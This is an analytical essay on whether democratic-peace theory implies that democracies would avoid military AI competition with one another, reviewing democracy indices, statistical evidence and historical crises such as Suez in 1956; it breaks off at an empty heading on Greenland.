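# Whether democracies would hold back from military competition with each other over advanced AI

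## The claim that democracies restrain each other, and how it applies to AI

The democratic peace is the finding that pairs of democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a Stanford University survey of the research, counts it among the few regularities in international relations that come close to a law. Scholars still disagree about what causes it and how far it extends, and AI gives the second question some practical importance. Several democracies are investing in AI for their armed forces, and if AI systems come to do much of the work of soldiers, analysts and engineers, a lead in AI may bring power over friends as well as enemies. Whether democracies would then show restraint toward each other depends on which actions they have avoided so far, and why.

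### Three versions of the claim

The claim that democracies are peaceful has three versions. The national version holds that they are peaceful in general. The pairwise version holds that they are peaceful only towards each other (conflict researchers call a pair of states a dyad). The systemic version holds that a world with more democracies has less war. Gleditsch and Hegre (1997), in *Peace and Democracy*, reported that scholars regarded the pairwise version as well established, that most saw no significant link between democracy and how often a state goes to war, and that few had studied the system as a whole.

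The national version of the claim dates back at least to 1919, when the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that only war profiteers and military aristocrats gain from war, so no democracy would keep paying for it. The political scientist Michael Doyle disputes this in *Liberal internationalism*, citing the colonial wars of Britain and France, the American war with Mexico and many other American interventions. He concludes that liberal states have made a separate peace only among themselves.

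Gleditsch and Hegre showed that even if democracies never fight each other, a world with more democracies does not necessarily have less war. If democracies fight as often as other states do, but never fight each other, then all their wars are with autocracies, and a mixed pair must be more prone to war than a pair of autocracies. The first democracies in a world of autocracies create many mixed pairs and hardly any democratic ones. Suppose, for illustration, that two autocracies fight at a rate of 1, a mixed pair at a rate of 2 and two democracies at a rate of 0. With a share *d* of democracies among a large number of states, the average rate over all pairs is (1 − *d*)² + 4*d*(1 − *d*). That rate is 1 when there are no democracies, peaks at 4/3 when a third of states are democratic, returns to 1 at two thirds, and falls below 1 only beyond that point.

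The pairwise version of the claim, that democracies show restraint toward each other, is the relevant one when two democracies compete over AI. It gives no reason to expect a democracy to show restraint toward an autocracy.

### From Kant to a working definition

Kant set out the idea in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795, translated 2012), before there was any data on it. He argued that if a government needed its citizens' consent to go to war, they would hesitate, because they would have to do the fighting, pay for it themselves, repair the damage and carry the debt. He thought a monarch who owns the state could start a war for petty reasons, because he would give up none of his banquets or hunting. Kant called the peaceful constitution "republican", which he distinguished from "democratic". He meant representative government with the executive separate from the legislature, and he considered rule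 by everyone at once a form of despotism. Most countries now called democracies are republics in his sense.

Consent alone doesn't explain why democracies would avoid war with each other in particular, since citizens who fear the burdens of war should fear them whoever the enemy is. Doyle therefore reads Kant's argument as also requiring trade ties and respect between states that each believe the other's government rests on consent.

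*Elective Governments* (Babst, 1964), a short paper by an employee of Wisconsin's public welfare department, seems to have been the first systematic check of the pattern. Babst took a standard list of 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none in which two independent states with elected governments fought each other. His test for an elected government had four conditions: voters choose the legislature, which controls law and finance, at regular intervals and from at least two options; they choose the executive, directly or through the legislature; the ballot is secret, with some freedom of speech and press; and the country is independent when the war starts. The result depends a good deal on these conditions. They exclude the War of 1812 because the British king still dictated the choice of prime minister, and the American Civil War because the South was not yet an independent state.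 Babst called his test preliminary.

Doyle (1983), in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs*, turned the pattern into a research programme. He counted a state as liberal if it had a market economy with private property, legal rights for citizens, independence from other states, and a representative government that had lasted at least three years and controlled military and foreign affairs. He wrote that constitutionally secure liberal states had yet to go to war with one another, though they had fought many wars with other states. The hardest case is Germany before 1918. Germans elected their parliament, but Doyle excludes Germany because the emperor commanded the army and took an active part in foreign policy. Jaeger (2025), in *Why democracies stick together*, is less sure about excluding it, pointing out that elections and the press were free and parliament controlled the budget.

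A workable definition of democracy keeps what Babst's and Doyle's definitions share. A democracy is an independent state whose voters choose the legislature in regular, contested elections, with a secret ballot and a reasonably free press. The executive must answer to the voters or the legislature, and the elected government must control the armed forces in practice. States meet these conditions to different degrees, as indices of democracy reflect. "Regime type" means how a state chooses and constrains its rulers, and it ranges from full democracy to personal dictatorship.

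### Four kinds of restraint

A democracy can show restraint toward another democracy in at least four ways: by not fighting it, not threatening it with force, not acting against it covertly, and not racing it to arm. The evidence for restraint diminishes quickly from the first of these to the last.

Doyle thought that liberal states had come to regard even the threat of war against each other as illegitimate. Christopher Layne, a critic of the democratic peace, studied government records from four crises in which democracies came close to war, including the Anglo-American disputes over the ship *Trent* in 1861 and Venezuela's border in 1895. According to Democracy Action Lab's summary of his work, leaders in these crises weighed interests and power, and they threatened war and prepared for it when they saw vital interests at stake.

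The claim holds up less well for covert action. In a note to his list of wars, Doyle concedes that his definition excludes covert interventions, and that liberal regimes have directed some of these against other liberal regimes. His example is the American campaign to destabilise the elected government of Salvador Allende in Chile. Doyle finds it significant that governments do not publicly acknowledge such operations. This is a fair point, since a government that hides an operation presumably expects its own public to object. But it means the restraint covered only what the public could see, which is a problem for applying the claim to AI, whose likely uses include secretly breaking into computer networks.

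The early studies counted wars, so they offer almost no evidence about arms races. Kant wrote that standing armies drive states into a contest of numbers "which has no limit", and can make peace so expensive that rulers attack to end the burden. He proposed abolishing standing armies over time, and he listed this separately from the republican constitution, which suggests that he did not expect the constitution to solve the problem alone. Democracy Action Lab is more hopeful. It argues that the pattern of peace results in "security communities", whose members neither expect hostility from each other nor prepare for it. If that were true of all pairs of democracies, restraint in arming would follow, but a count of wars cannot show that it is true.

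Two invented democracies, Norvia and Estmark, share a border and have been at peace for a century. Norvia's intelligence service buys an AI system that finds weaknesses in foreign networks, mainly for use against a distant autocracy. Estmark's generals cannot tell how good the system is or which country it is meant to target, so they ask for a larger one. Norvia's parliament sees Estmark's new budget and doubles its own. Ten years later, each country spends eight times what it did at the start and has cut back on testing to field new versions sooner. Neither has attacked the other, threatened it or broken into its networks. A researcher who records wars would add ten more years of peace for this pair and count them as evidence for the democratic peace.

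Democracies could therefore never go to war with each other and still compete militarily to almost any degree. States that truly do not expect to fight have less reason to arm against each other, and Norvia and Estmark had every chance to meet and share information. But evidence about war does not settle how much the expectation of peace reduces military competition in practice.

### Military AI, advanced AI and the question of an arms race

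Military AI is AI that armed forces and intelligence services use. It includes software that sorts drone footage, systems that analyse intelligence and recommend targets for airstrikes, tools for cyber operations, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Advanced AI is general-purpose AI at or beyond today's frontier, whoever owns it. Its most advanced forms, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, are still hypothetical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines the first as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and the second as AI that would be far more capable than that. Military AI and advanced AI overlap, because armed forces can use general-purpose models, but a government could accept limits on one and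 not the other.

The Pentagon asked for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, according to The Indian Express, in *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), and some researchers put Chinese spending at a comparable level. Outsiders can't give precise figures because budgets are secret and the United States spreads its AI money over many programmes.

Whether all this amounts to an arms race is disputed, and the dispute is largely about motives. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive arming makes others feel less safe, so they arm too. Doyle explains that because no world government guarantees anyone's safety, and being caught unarmed by a surprise attack is worse than paying for weapons, each state arms and all of them end up worse off. In an arms race in the stricter sense, at least one side wants to be ahead. If each side would rather that neither armed than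 be the only one armed, a promise that both believe is enough to stop them arming, and trust between democracies might make such a promise believable. But trust doesn't help when a state values a lead more than mutual restraint, because the side that trusts it falls behind.

Those who see an arms race can cite recent Chinese and American work on military drones. After a parade in Beijing featured drones that fly into battle alongside fighter jets, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme lagged behind and pressed companies to speed up. Anduril, a Californian defence firm, then began building similar drones three months ahead of schedule. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) also say in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that arms race dynamics are already observable. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, objects to the term "arms race".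 He told The Indian Express that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that nobody talks about an electricity arms race.

Horowitz's comparison fits the spread of AI through logistics and paperwork. It fits less well when one government rushes drones into production because another has displayed its own. General-purpose models are harder to classify, because companies would spend heavily on them even without a military rival. Total spending is therefore a poor sign of military competition, and a better one is whether one state's programme changes when the other's does. Rendall and colleagues find that Americans have widely adopted the language of a race, while China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They fear that this language could start a race, because if states believe the first to get there might dominate the world, those that are behind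 have a reason to hurry.

All of these moves are between the United States, a democracy, and China, an autocracy, while the democratic peace is a claim only about pairs of democracies. The closest example of competition between democracies in The Indian Express's reporting is Europe, where Britain, France, Germany and Poland are building up their forces while it is unclear how firmly Trump's government supports NATO. But a state that arms because it may lose a democratic ally is not arming against that ally, at least not yet.

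### The proposed causes, and what AI does to them

Scholars have not settled why democracies have held back from fighting each other. Four of the proposed causes are especially relevant here because each depends on a condition that AI could change.

Kant's own explanation is that voters who would bear the burdens of a war can refuse it, but machines that fight in place of soldiers would remove much of that burden. Another explanation is that democracies debate and budget in public, which lets others judge what they have and what they intend. But AI, as Rendall and colleagues observe, is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and existing measurements of what it can do are imprecise. A third explanation is that other governments can trust a democracy's promises because a leader who breaks a public commitment or backs down from a public threat is penalized politically at home, an effect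 political scientists call audience costs. A sudden jump in AI capability could make the gain from breaking a promise larger than any such penalty. Finally, legislatures and public debate slow a democracy's decisions, which leaves time for a settlement. AI shortens the time available in a crisis, and Kempkey and colleagues list this compression among five factors that recur across the routes they describe from small conflicts to catastrophe.

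Doyle insists that institutions, ideas and commercial ties produce peace between democracies only in combination. If he is right, AI could undermine that peace by disabling just one of them, whereas the peace could survive that loss if each works independently. Realists, who explain the behaviour of states by power and security, would reject both views. In Jaeger's account of their view, democracies kept the peace because a common enemy pushed them into the same alliances. If so, the future of those alliances matters more than anything AI does to voters or legislatures.

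History is also a reason to doubt that AI will make much difference to peace among democracies. Doyle pointed out that peace among liberal states persisted while military technology repeatedly shifted the balance between attack and defence. AI might be one more such shift. But the earlier ones mostly changed the odds in battle. People still did the fighting, and governments still had time to think, except where nuclear missiles had already cut that time to minutes.

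## How states are measured as democratic or autocratic

To test whether democracies avoid war with each other, a researcher needs a score for every state in every year. Babst relied on four conditions and his own judgement. Later scholars mostly draw on Polity, V-Dem, Freedom House or a yes-or-no list. These sources agree about Denmark and North Korea, but they often disagree about the states in between, and in 2026 they disagree about the United States.

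### What each measure counts

Most statistical work on the democratic peace has used Polity, a scale from −10 to +10 maintained by the Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group. Polity's coders judge six features of a country's institutions. Three concern how the chief executive takes office, one concerns how far other bodies constrain the executive, and two concern how people compete and take part in politics. The coders turn these judgements into a democracy score and an autocracy score, each out of 10, and subtract the second from the first. The usual cut-off for a democracy is +6.

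According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*, the data cover only the central government and the groups acting within its authority. They therefore exclude separatist regions. The six features do not include the share of adults who can vote, so a state could get a high score while most of its adults had no vote. Scores near zero are hard to interpret because quite different mixtures of democratic and autocratic features give the same total.

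V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a project based at the University of Gothenburg. It surveys country experts, ideally at least five for each question, and combines their answers in a statistical model that also gives a margin of error. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers freedom of association, suffrage, clean elections, elected officials and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of these elements and the other half is their product, so one very low element pulls the whole score down. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties and the checks that courts and the legislature place on the executive.

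*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), also sorts states into four categories. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free or fair enough. An electoral democracy holds free and fair ones, and a liberal democracy also has effective checks on the executive and equality before the law. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between these categories arbitrary and warn that two states in one category may be quite different. The report counts 87 democracies at the end of 2025, but given the margins of error, the true number could be from 74 to 95.

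Freedom House, a pro-democracy group in Washington, rates the freedom people have in practice. Its report *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) classifies each country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free using a political rights score of up to 40 and a civil liberties score of up to 60. Outside analysts propose the scores, and advisers and staff at Freedom House then reach a consensus. The ratings begin in the 1970s, so they cannot be used to study earlier wars. The total score also does not show whether a country lost points over its elections, courts or press.

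Simpler lists classify each country as either democratic or not. Boix, Miller and Rosato's *A Complete Data Set of Political Regimes, 1800-2007* counts a country as democratic if it chooses its leaders in free and fair elections (contestation) and enough people have the vote (participation). Such lists give little weight to civil rights, and the participation test can be easy to pass. The updated data, described in *Boix-Miller-Rosato Dichotomous Coding of Democracy, 1800-2020*, include a separate version that also requires a level of female suffrage. A test of that kind would exclude Switzerland until 1971, when women gained the vote in national elections.

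### From single states to pairs

Many studies only record whether both states in a pair score above some threshold. Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez (2018), in *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace*, cite a count of at least 18 ways scholars have used Polity to decide which states are democracies.

Whether Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus counts as a war between democracies depends on the measure of democracy. V-Dem's four-category measure classifies both states as electoral democracies that year. A researcher who accepts electoral democracies would count the war, but one who requires liberal democracy would not, since neither state met that standard. Boix and colleagues classify Turkey as a democracy but not Cyprus, so the war would not count on their list either. An annual score is also imprecise for 1974, because a coup overthrew the Cypriot president five days before the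 invasion.

The weakest-link rule avoids a cut-off by giving each pair of states the score of its less democratic member. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.4, as does a pair in which both states score 0.4. The reasoning is that a war needs only one attacker, so the risk depends on the state whose leaders face fewer constraints. William Dixon used the rule in a 1994 article on how democracies settle disputes, and John Oneal and Bruce Russett later made it common practice.

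Altman and colleagues think this discards useful information. Their model, published in a journal as *An interactive model of democratic peace* (2021), includes both the average of each pair's scores and the spread between them. They applied it to pairs of states from 1900 to 2000, using V-Dem's electoral index and allowing for distance, alliances, trade and power. In the 2018 version, each additional unit of average democracy was associated with about 4 per cent lower odds of war, and each additional unit of spread with 3 per cent higher odds. They also drew two lines on a graph of average against spread to mark off a "zone of peace" and a "risk region". A pair in the risk region was about 40 times as likely to go to war as a pair outside it.

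The two methods are more similar than they look, because the lines that Altman and colleagues drew are weakest-link rules, which depend only on the score of the less democratic state in a pair. If the higher score is *a* and the lower score is *b*, the average is (*a* + *b*)/2 and the spread is *a* − *b*, so the average minus half the spread is *b*. The lines are average = 0.5 × spread + 0.60 and average = 0.5 × spread + 0.25. The zone of peace is therefore every pair whose less democratic member scores at least 0.60, and the risk region is every pair whose less democratic member scores 0.25 or below.

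Their regression estimates for war are consistent with this. Rewritten in terms of *a* and *b*, they give the less democratic state's score about six times the weight of the more democratic state's. For militarized disputes in general, which include threats and minor clashes, the ratio is only about three, and a higher score for the more democratic state is associated with more disputes if the other state's score is held fixed. The weakest-link rule therefore loses little information in studies of war, but rather more in studies of militarized disputes in general.

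Altman and colleagues report no war in the zone of peace, but they set its border after seeing where the wars were. Lithuania, which fought Poland in 1920, scored 0.59 that year, with a margin of error from 0.54 to 0.64. A slightly lower border would have put that war inside the zone.

### Whether perception matters more than coding

Scholars often assign these scores decades after the event, and a government deciding whether to trust a neighbour is unlikely to consult them. In 1994 the political scientist John Owen argued, in *How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace*, that liberal states hold back from fighting states they believe to be liberal. Liberals expect a government that answers to free citizens to want peace and keep its word, and they doubt that other governments will do either. Where they can publish their views and vote leaders out, they can obstruct a war, but they have no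 reason to do so unless they see the opposing state as liberal. Owen's cases include the War of 1812, when few Americans saw Britain, with its king, as a democracy. By the Venezuelan crisis of 1895, Britain had given many more men the vote, and many Americans considered it democratic.

In his 1995 article *The Subjectivity of the "Democratic" Peace*, Ido Oren attacked the democratic peace thesis itself by tracing how American political scientists' perceptions of Imperial Germany changed. In the late nineteenth century, leading figures including John Burgess and the young Woodrow Wilson admired Germany as an advanced constitutional state. Its constitution changed little before 1917, but as its relations with the United States soured, Americans came to describe it as an autocracy. Oren concluded that Americans had gradually settled on criteria for democracy that made their friends look similar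 to them and their enemies look different, and that modern datasets inherited these criteria.

If Oren is right, the democratic peace is partly circular. A state that becomes a rival loses the label "democracy" because of the rivalry, so a war against it does not count as a war between democracies. Oren's criticism could apply to the scholars who code the data or to the governments and publics who make decisions about war.

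Researchers who classify states today do not seem to relabel them to suit Western alliances. Nord and colleagues classify Ukraine, which Western governments have armed against Russia, as an electoral autocracy, the same category as Russia. They also put Hungary and Turkey, both NATO members, in that category. The harshest current assessment of the United States comes from an American institute.

Coders revise scores for past years knowing how events turned out. V-Dem recalculates its entire dataset every year. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Research and Development* reports that its revision of Polity altered about 20 per cent of the data points for the first 74 countries completed. Altman and colleagues also find the democratic peace with a measure other than Polity, which offers some reassurance but only partly answers Oren, who objects to the criteria. V-Dem's electoral index and the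 list by Boix and colleagues both build on the political scientist Robert Dahl's account of democracy, so they are not independent judgements of what democracy is.

For governments and publics, the useful evidence is the order in which crises, institutional changes and changes of opinion occurred. Owen predicted that liberals would not change their view of a foreign state during a crisis unless its institutions changed, and he found support for this in his cases. American opinion of Germany did change without much change in Germany, but this took about two decades, and Wilson and others had mainly admired German administration and law rather than voters' control over the emperor and his army. Germany was also a borderline case, with an elected parliament and an unelected executive, so Americans could relabel it by shifting their emphasis from one to the other. That would be harder with a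 country whose voters regularly remove its government.

Relabelling therefore seems possible but slow, and most likely for states near the line between democracy and autocracy. A long competition over AI would leave enough time for it. Suppose Estmark's politicians began to describe Norvia as a country run by its AI companies, even though its elections and constitution had not changed. By Owen's argument, Estmark's voters would then have less reason to oppose threats against Norvia, whatever its V-Dem score.

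### States in transition

A score for a single year also doesn't show whether a state is becoming more or less democratic. In 1995 Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued in *Democratization and War* that states becoming more democratic are unusually prone to war. They compared Polity scores with lists of wars from the early nineteenth century to 1980. States that went directly from full autocracy to mass democracy were about twice as likely to fight in the following decade as states that stayed autocratic. States moving towards autocracy also fought more than states that did not change. Mansfield and Snyder argue that democratizing states are prone to war because elections often arrive before strong parties, courts and a responsible press. Generals and officials who fear losing power then compete with new politicians for votes by appealing to nationalism, and may be unable to back down from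 their promises.

Critics have disputed the statistics behind the claim that democratization causes war. In *Democratizing for Peace* (1998), Michael Ward and Kristian Gleditsch found that steady democratization lowers the risk of war, while sharp swings and reversals raise it. Mansfield and Snyder later narrowed their claim to incomplete transitions in states with weak institutions. In *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?* (2009), Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson traced the result for these cases to a handful of wars around the break-up of the Ottoman Empire. The general claim now looks weak. The narrower idea that unstable institutions are dangerous has held up better, and it applies to backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 becoming more democratic.

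Polity's coders give a special code to a state in transition, and *govt_polity*, a guide to one version of the data, explains that this version fills the transition years with values between the scores before and after. A state whose institutions were in turmoil can then look as if it changed gradually.

### Four classifications in 2026

The table gives V-Dem's assessments for the end of 2025, which it published in March 2026, beside Freedom House's ratings. Freedom House's 2026 edition covers 2025, and its 2025 edition covers 2024.

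| State | Category, Nord and colleagues | Electoral index | Liberal index | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.74 | 0.57 | Free, 81 of 100 (2026 edition) |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | 0.69 | 0.59 | Free (2025 edition) |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.38 | 0.26 | Partly Free (2025 edition) |
| Turkey | Electoral autocracy | 0.29 | 0.11 | Not Free (2025 edition) |

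The two sources agree about Turkey. V-Dem places India clearly below its threshold for democracy, while Freedom House puts it in a middle category that doesn't settle whether it is a democracy. Freedom House rates Israel Free, but V-Dem stopped classifying it as a liberal democracy in 2023. Both organisations rate the Palestinian territories separately, so Israel's scores leave out most of the Palestinians who live under its occupation.

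The indices disagree most about the United States. V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years, after its score on the liberal index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a year. Freedom House lowered its score by three points but still rates it Free. Pew Research Center reports that the Economist Intelligence Unit's index gave it 7.65 out of 10 for 2025 and classed it as a "flawed democracy". The Center for Systemic Peace scored it at +5 for 2020 and +8 for 2021, then recorded a transition from 1 July 2024, when the Supreme Court granted presidents broad legal immunity. Since 20 January 2025 the Center has scored the country at 0, below its threshold for a democracy.

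All four sources record a decline in American democracy, but they differ on how much weight to give the weakening of limits on the president. Polity has only six components, and its coders now put executive authority in the lowest class, "unlimited", while still rating elections as competitive. The "unlimited" rating is hard to reconcile with Nord and colleagues' report that many provisions of Trump's March 2025 order on elections have been blocked. V-Dem also finds the largest damage in Congress's checks on the president, but its index includes elections, which its experts reassess only in election years. The November 2026 midterms will give them their first new evidence on American elections since 2024.

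A study of restraint between democracies in 2026 could therefore reach different answers depending on how it measured democracy. The United States and France are a jointly democratic pair under V-Dem's electoral standard but not its liberal one. Under Polity's current score, no pair that includes the United States qualifies, so a study using that score would have to leave out the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are developing their models.

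## The record of war and threats between democracies

The choice of democracy index matters less for war than for threats and minor clashes, because few wars have been fought between two states that could plausibly be called democracies. Scholars argue mostly about whether democracy is the reason such wars are rare. Democracies have threatened each other more often than one would expect from how rarely they have fought.

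### Counting the wars

Most researchers use the definition of war from the Correlates of War dataset, which is fighting between independent states in which at least 1,000 soldiers die in battle. *Regime Types and International Conflict, 1816-1976* (Maoz and Abdolali, 1989) examined almost every pair of states in every year, or 271,904 observations according to Ray's review, *Does Democracy Cause Peace?* (1998). It found no relation between an individual state's regime type and its involvement in conflict, but pairs of democracies rarely clashed and never fought a war with each other.

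The count of zero wars between democracies depends on how a researcher defines democracy. Critics have proposed many exceptions, including the War of 1812, the Boer War, the Spanish-American War and Finland's part in the Second World War, which put it formally at war with the Soviet Union's democratic allies. Ray suggests counting a state as democratic only if voters choose the executive and the legislature in competitive elections, at least half of all adults can vote, and an election has at least once moved power peacefully from one party to another. He argues that no two such states have been on opposite sides of a war. But a country in which only men could vote would barely reach one half, so his test excludes most of the nineteenth century, and France until 1944. A stricter definition produces fewer exceptions partly because it leaves fewer democracies that could have fought each other.

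Democracies also seem to show each other restraint in some conduct short of war. *Beneath the Surface*, a study of how states treated each other between 1953 and 1978, found that more democratic states were more cooperative in general, and most of all towards other democracies.

### Whether the peace is luck

About 99 per cent of pairs of states are at peace in an average year, and until recently there were few democracies. In 1994 David Spiro argued in *The Insignificance of the Liberal Peace* that the absence of war between democracies is therefore not statistically significant for most of the past two centuries. He added that the results of studies finding otherwise depended heavily on their definitions.

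If democracies fought each other at the same rate as other states, and that rate produced one war between them every ten years, about 90 per cent of years would still pass without one. A single peaceful year is therefore almost no evidence that they fight each other less. Over fifty years, the expected number of wars would be five, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. Maoz and Abdolali pooled the years in roughly this way and found that zero wars was significantly fewer than expected. But pooling treats each year as a separate trial, and peace between Canada and the United States in 1970 and 1971 is hardly two separate pieces of evidence. If only one year in ten counts as a separate trial, the expected number of wars falls to 0.5 and the chance of seeing none rises to 61 per cent.

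Spiro's objection has weakened as democracies have multiplied. Luck might explain the peace between democracies in the nineteenth century, but it is a poor explanation for the whole record. The political scientist R. J. Rummel got a statistically significant result from the years 1976 to 1980 alone. In *The Democratic Peace*, Dafoe, Oneal and Russett responded to a later claim that the effect had faded as democracy spread. Using corrected data and tests, they found that pairs of democracies became more peaceful as the share of democracies grew.

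### The figure of 47

A more serious possibility is a confounder, a factor that makes a pair of states more likely to be democratic and also more likely to be at peace. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that such a factor would have to be 47 times more common in democratic pairs than in other pairs to explain the result away.

In data for 1950 to 1992, under one classification of democracies, pairs of countries that were not both democracies went to war at about 47 times the rate of democratic pairs. Suppose democracy has no effect and wars happen only where there is some hidden danger, such as an unsettled border. If 1 per cent of democratic pairs have an unsettled border, about 47 per cent of the other pairs must have one to produce the gap. The danger must also multiply the risk of war at least 47 times, because a weaker cause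 could not produce so large a gap however unevenly it was spread.

If the hidden factor protects against war, its prevalence does not need to differ as much between democratic pairs and other pairs. Suppose the factor rules out war completely, and 99 per cent of democratic pairs have it, against 53 per cent of the others. Then 1 per cent of democratic pairs and 47 per cent of the others are unprotected, so the gap in war is again 47-fold, although the protection is less than twice as common among democratic pairs. An alliance system that included nearly all democratic pairs and about half of the others would fit this description, if it reduced the risk of war that much.

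The comparison with smoking uses the same method. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether a hidden factor, such as a hormone, made people both smoke and develop lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so to explain the link, the factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. The corresponding figure of 47 for democracy and peace is a little more than five times as large, so Imai and Lo call that link at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

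There are several reasons to doubt this comparison. The evidence on smoking includes very large numbers of deaths, experiments on animals and the lower risk of people who quit, whereas the rate for democratic pairs depends on very few wars. In the data behind the figure, democracies were at war with each other only in the 1970s. If that was a single war, a second would have cut the ratio to about 24. Under three other classifications, there was no war between democracies, so the ratio is infinite. Smokers also fall ill more or less independently, while a single superpower can keep the peace in hundreds of pairs at once. Finally, the figure covers only war. For militarized disputes of all kinds, the same data give a ratio between 2.1 and 2.6, well below the figure for smoking.

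Chiba and Gartzke (2021), in *Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning*, argue that scholars understand the causes of democracy and of peace too poorly to rule out an unknown common cause, however many known ones a study includes. To get around this, they used the fertility rate, on the view that it influences conflict only by affecting whether a country is democratic. They argue that when women have fewer children, more of them study, earn and take part in politics, which favours democracy.

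Their working paper examines which state starts militarized disputes between neighbouring states, using data from 1960 to 2010. The coefficients from an ordinary regression imply the familiar result that a democracy starts disputes with a democratic neighbour about half as often as a similar non-democracy does. After the correction, they imply that the democracy starts them about 1.6 times as often as the non-democracy.

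This reversal is surprising enough to call for caution. By a common rule of thumb, the link between fertility and democracy in the paper's data is only just strong enough for the method to be reliable. Nobody can test directly whether fertility affects conflict other than through democracy, although the most obvious way, large numbers of young men in high-fertility countries, would bias the result towards the democratic peace. And because the paper studies disputes, most of which kill nobody, it does not explain the absence of wars between democracies. It still weakens any confidence that democracies avoid threatening each other because they are democracies.

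### Trade, finance and alliances

Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) attributed the peace to economic development, open financial markets and shared interests rather than to democracy itself. As Democracy Action Lab summarises his argument, wealth in advanced economies lies in mobile and intangible assets, which an invader cannot easily seize, and financial ties give governments ways to settle disputes without force. For example, a government that makes threats frightens investors, and its willingness to accept the economic losses shows its rival how serious it is.

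Imai and Lo tested the factors in Gartzke's data one at a time. Over the whole period, none differed enough between democratic and other pairs of states and was also linked closely enough to conflict to explain even the smaller effect on disputes. But development, trade and finance tend to occur together, and several moderate causes could jointly explain the effect.

Adding all of these variables to a regression would not settle the matter either. Holding market openness constant removes part of democracy's effect if democracy leads countries to open their markets, but leaving openness out overstates that effect if open markets lead to democracy. Chiba and Gartzke see this as one reason scholars using much the same data reach opposite conclusions.

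Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in the 1990s that peace between democracies reflects Cold War alliances. They found that before 1914, pairs of democracies were no less likely than other pairs of states to go to war with each other, and that a clear difference appeared only after 1945. In 2015 Patrick McDonald extended the argument to great-power dominance in general. He argued that the winners of major wars build international orders in which weaker states become both more democratic and more peaceful.

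Ray thinks both statistics and common sense count against the Cold War explanation. A common enemy didn't always keep partners at peace. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary, its own ally, in 1956, and El Salvador and Honduras, both partners of the United States, fought in 1969. Democracies also stayed at peace with each other after the Soviet Union collapsed. As for McDonald's argument, Imai and Lo checked whether defensive alliances with great powers could account for the result, and found that such alliances were linked to a difference of only about a third in the risk of conflict. But a yes-or-no record of alliances is a crude measure of American influence. American occupiers shaped the postwar constitutions of West Germany and Japan, and American troops have stayed in both countries ever since.

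### Near-wars and occupations

Statistics on war leave out how crises ended. Two of Layne's four near-wars were decided by a plain difference in strength. In 1861 an American warship stopped the British mail ship *Trent* and seized two envoys from the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. Britain demanded their release and sent more than 10,000 soldiers to Canada. Lincoln's government, which was already fighting a civil war, let the envoys go. In 1898 a small French expedition met a much larger British force at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and France, whose navy was much weaker than Britain's, withdrew.

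Defenders of the democratic peace can reply that weak states often fight anyway, and that John Owen found that liberal opinion influenced some of the same crises. Relative power and liberal opinion may both have mattered. *Rivalries and the Democratic Peace in the Major Power Subsystem* statistically compared the effects of rivalry and democracy on conflict between the major powers from 1816 to 1992. Long-standing rivalry predicted disputes and wars better than whether both states were democracies, although regime type also helped predict them and rivalry's advantage shrank over time.

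Layne's last case is the most awkward for the democratic peace. In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to collect unpaid reparations, and killed more than a hundred German civilians. Germany was then a democracy, but the Treaty of Versailles had largely disarmed it, so it answered with strikes. The occupation does not count as a war because Germany was too weak to fight one, and battle deaths never came near 1,000. A large enough lead in military AI could likewise let one democracy impose its will on another without the episode counting as a war.

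### Suez, 1956

Democracies have also coerced each other without force. In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel that it would attack Egypt and they would then intervene, posing as peacemakers. They hid the plan from the United States, their most important ally, and landed troops in early November.

President Eisenhower used money and oil to press Britain and France to leave Egypt, without threatening to fight them. Britain was spending its dollar reserves to defend the pound, and Washington blocked it from borrowing from the International Monetary Fund until it agreed to leave. The United States also held back emergency oil supplies while the canal was closed. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, the day after its first paratroopers had landed, and its last troops left in December. France had arranged its own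 credit before the attack and wanted to continue, but could not do so without Britain.

Britain halted its Suez operation in 1956 mainly because it needed credit that its ally, the United States, could block. Voters and legislatures had little influence. The Labour opposition and large crowds in London protested, but the British government kept its majority in the House of Commons. Congress was not in session, and Americans were voting in a presidential election on the day of the ceasefire. The Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks, but this threat probably mattered less than the run on the pound.

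Neither Britain nor the United States seems to have considered war with the other during the Suez crisis, as one would expect of a security community. But the crisis is evidence against the broader claim that democracies do not coerce each other. Eisenhower could put pressure on Britain without military threats because it relied on American credit, and a state that relied on an ally's AI models or chips would be open to similar pressure.

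### Greenland, 2025 and 2026

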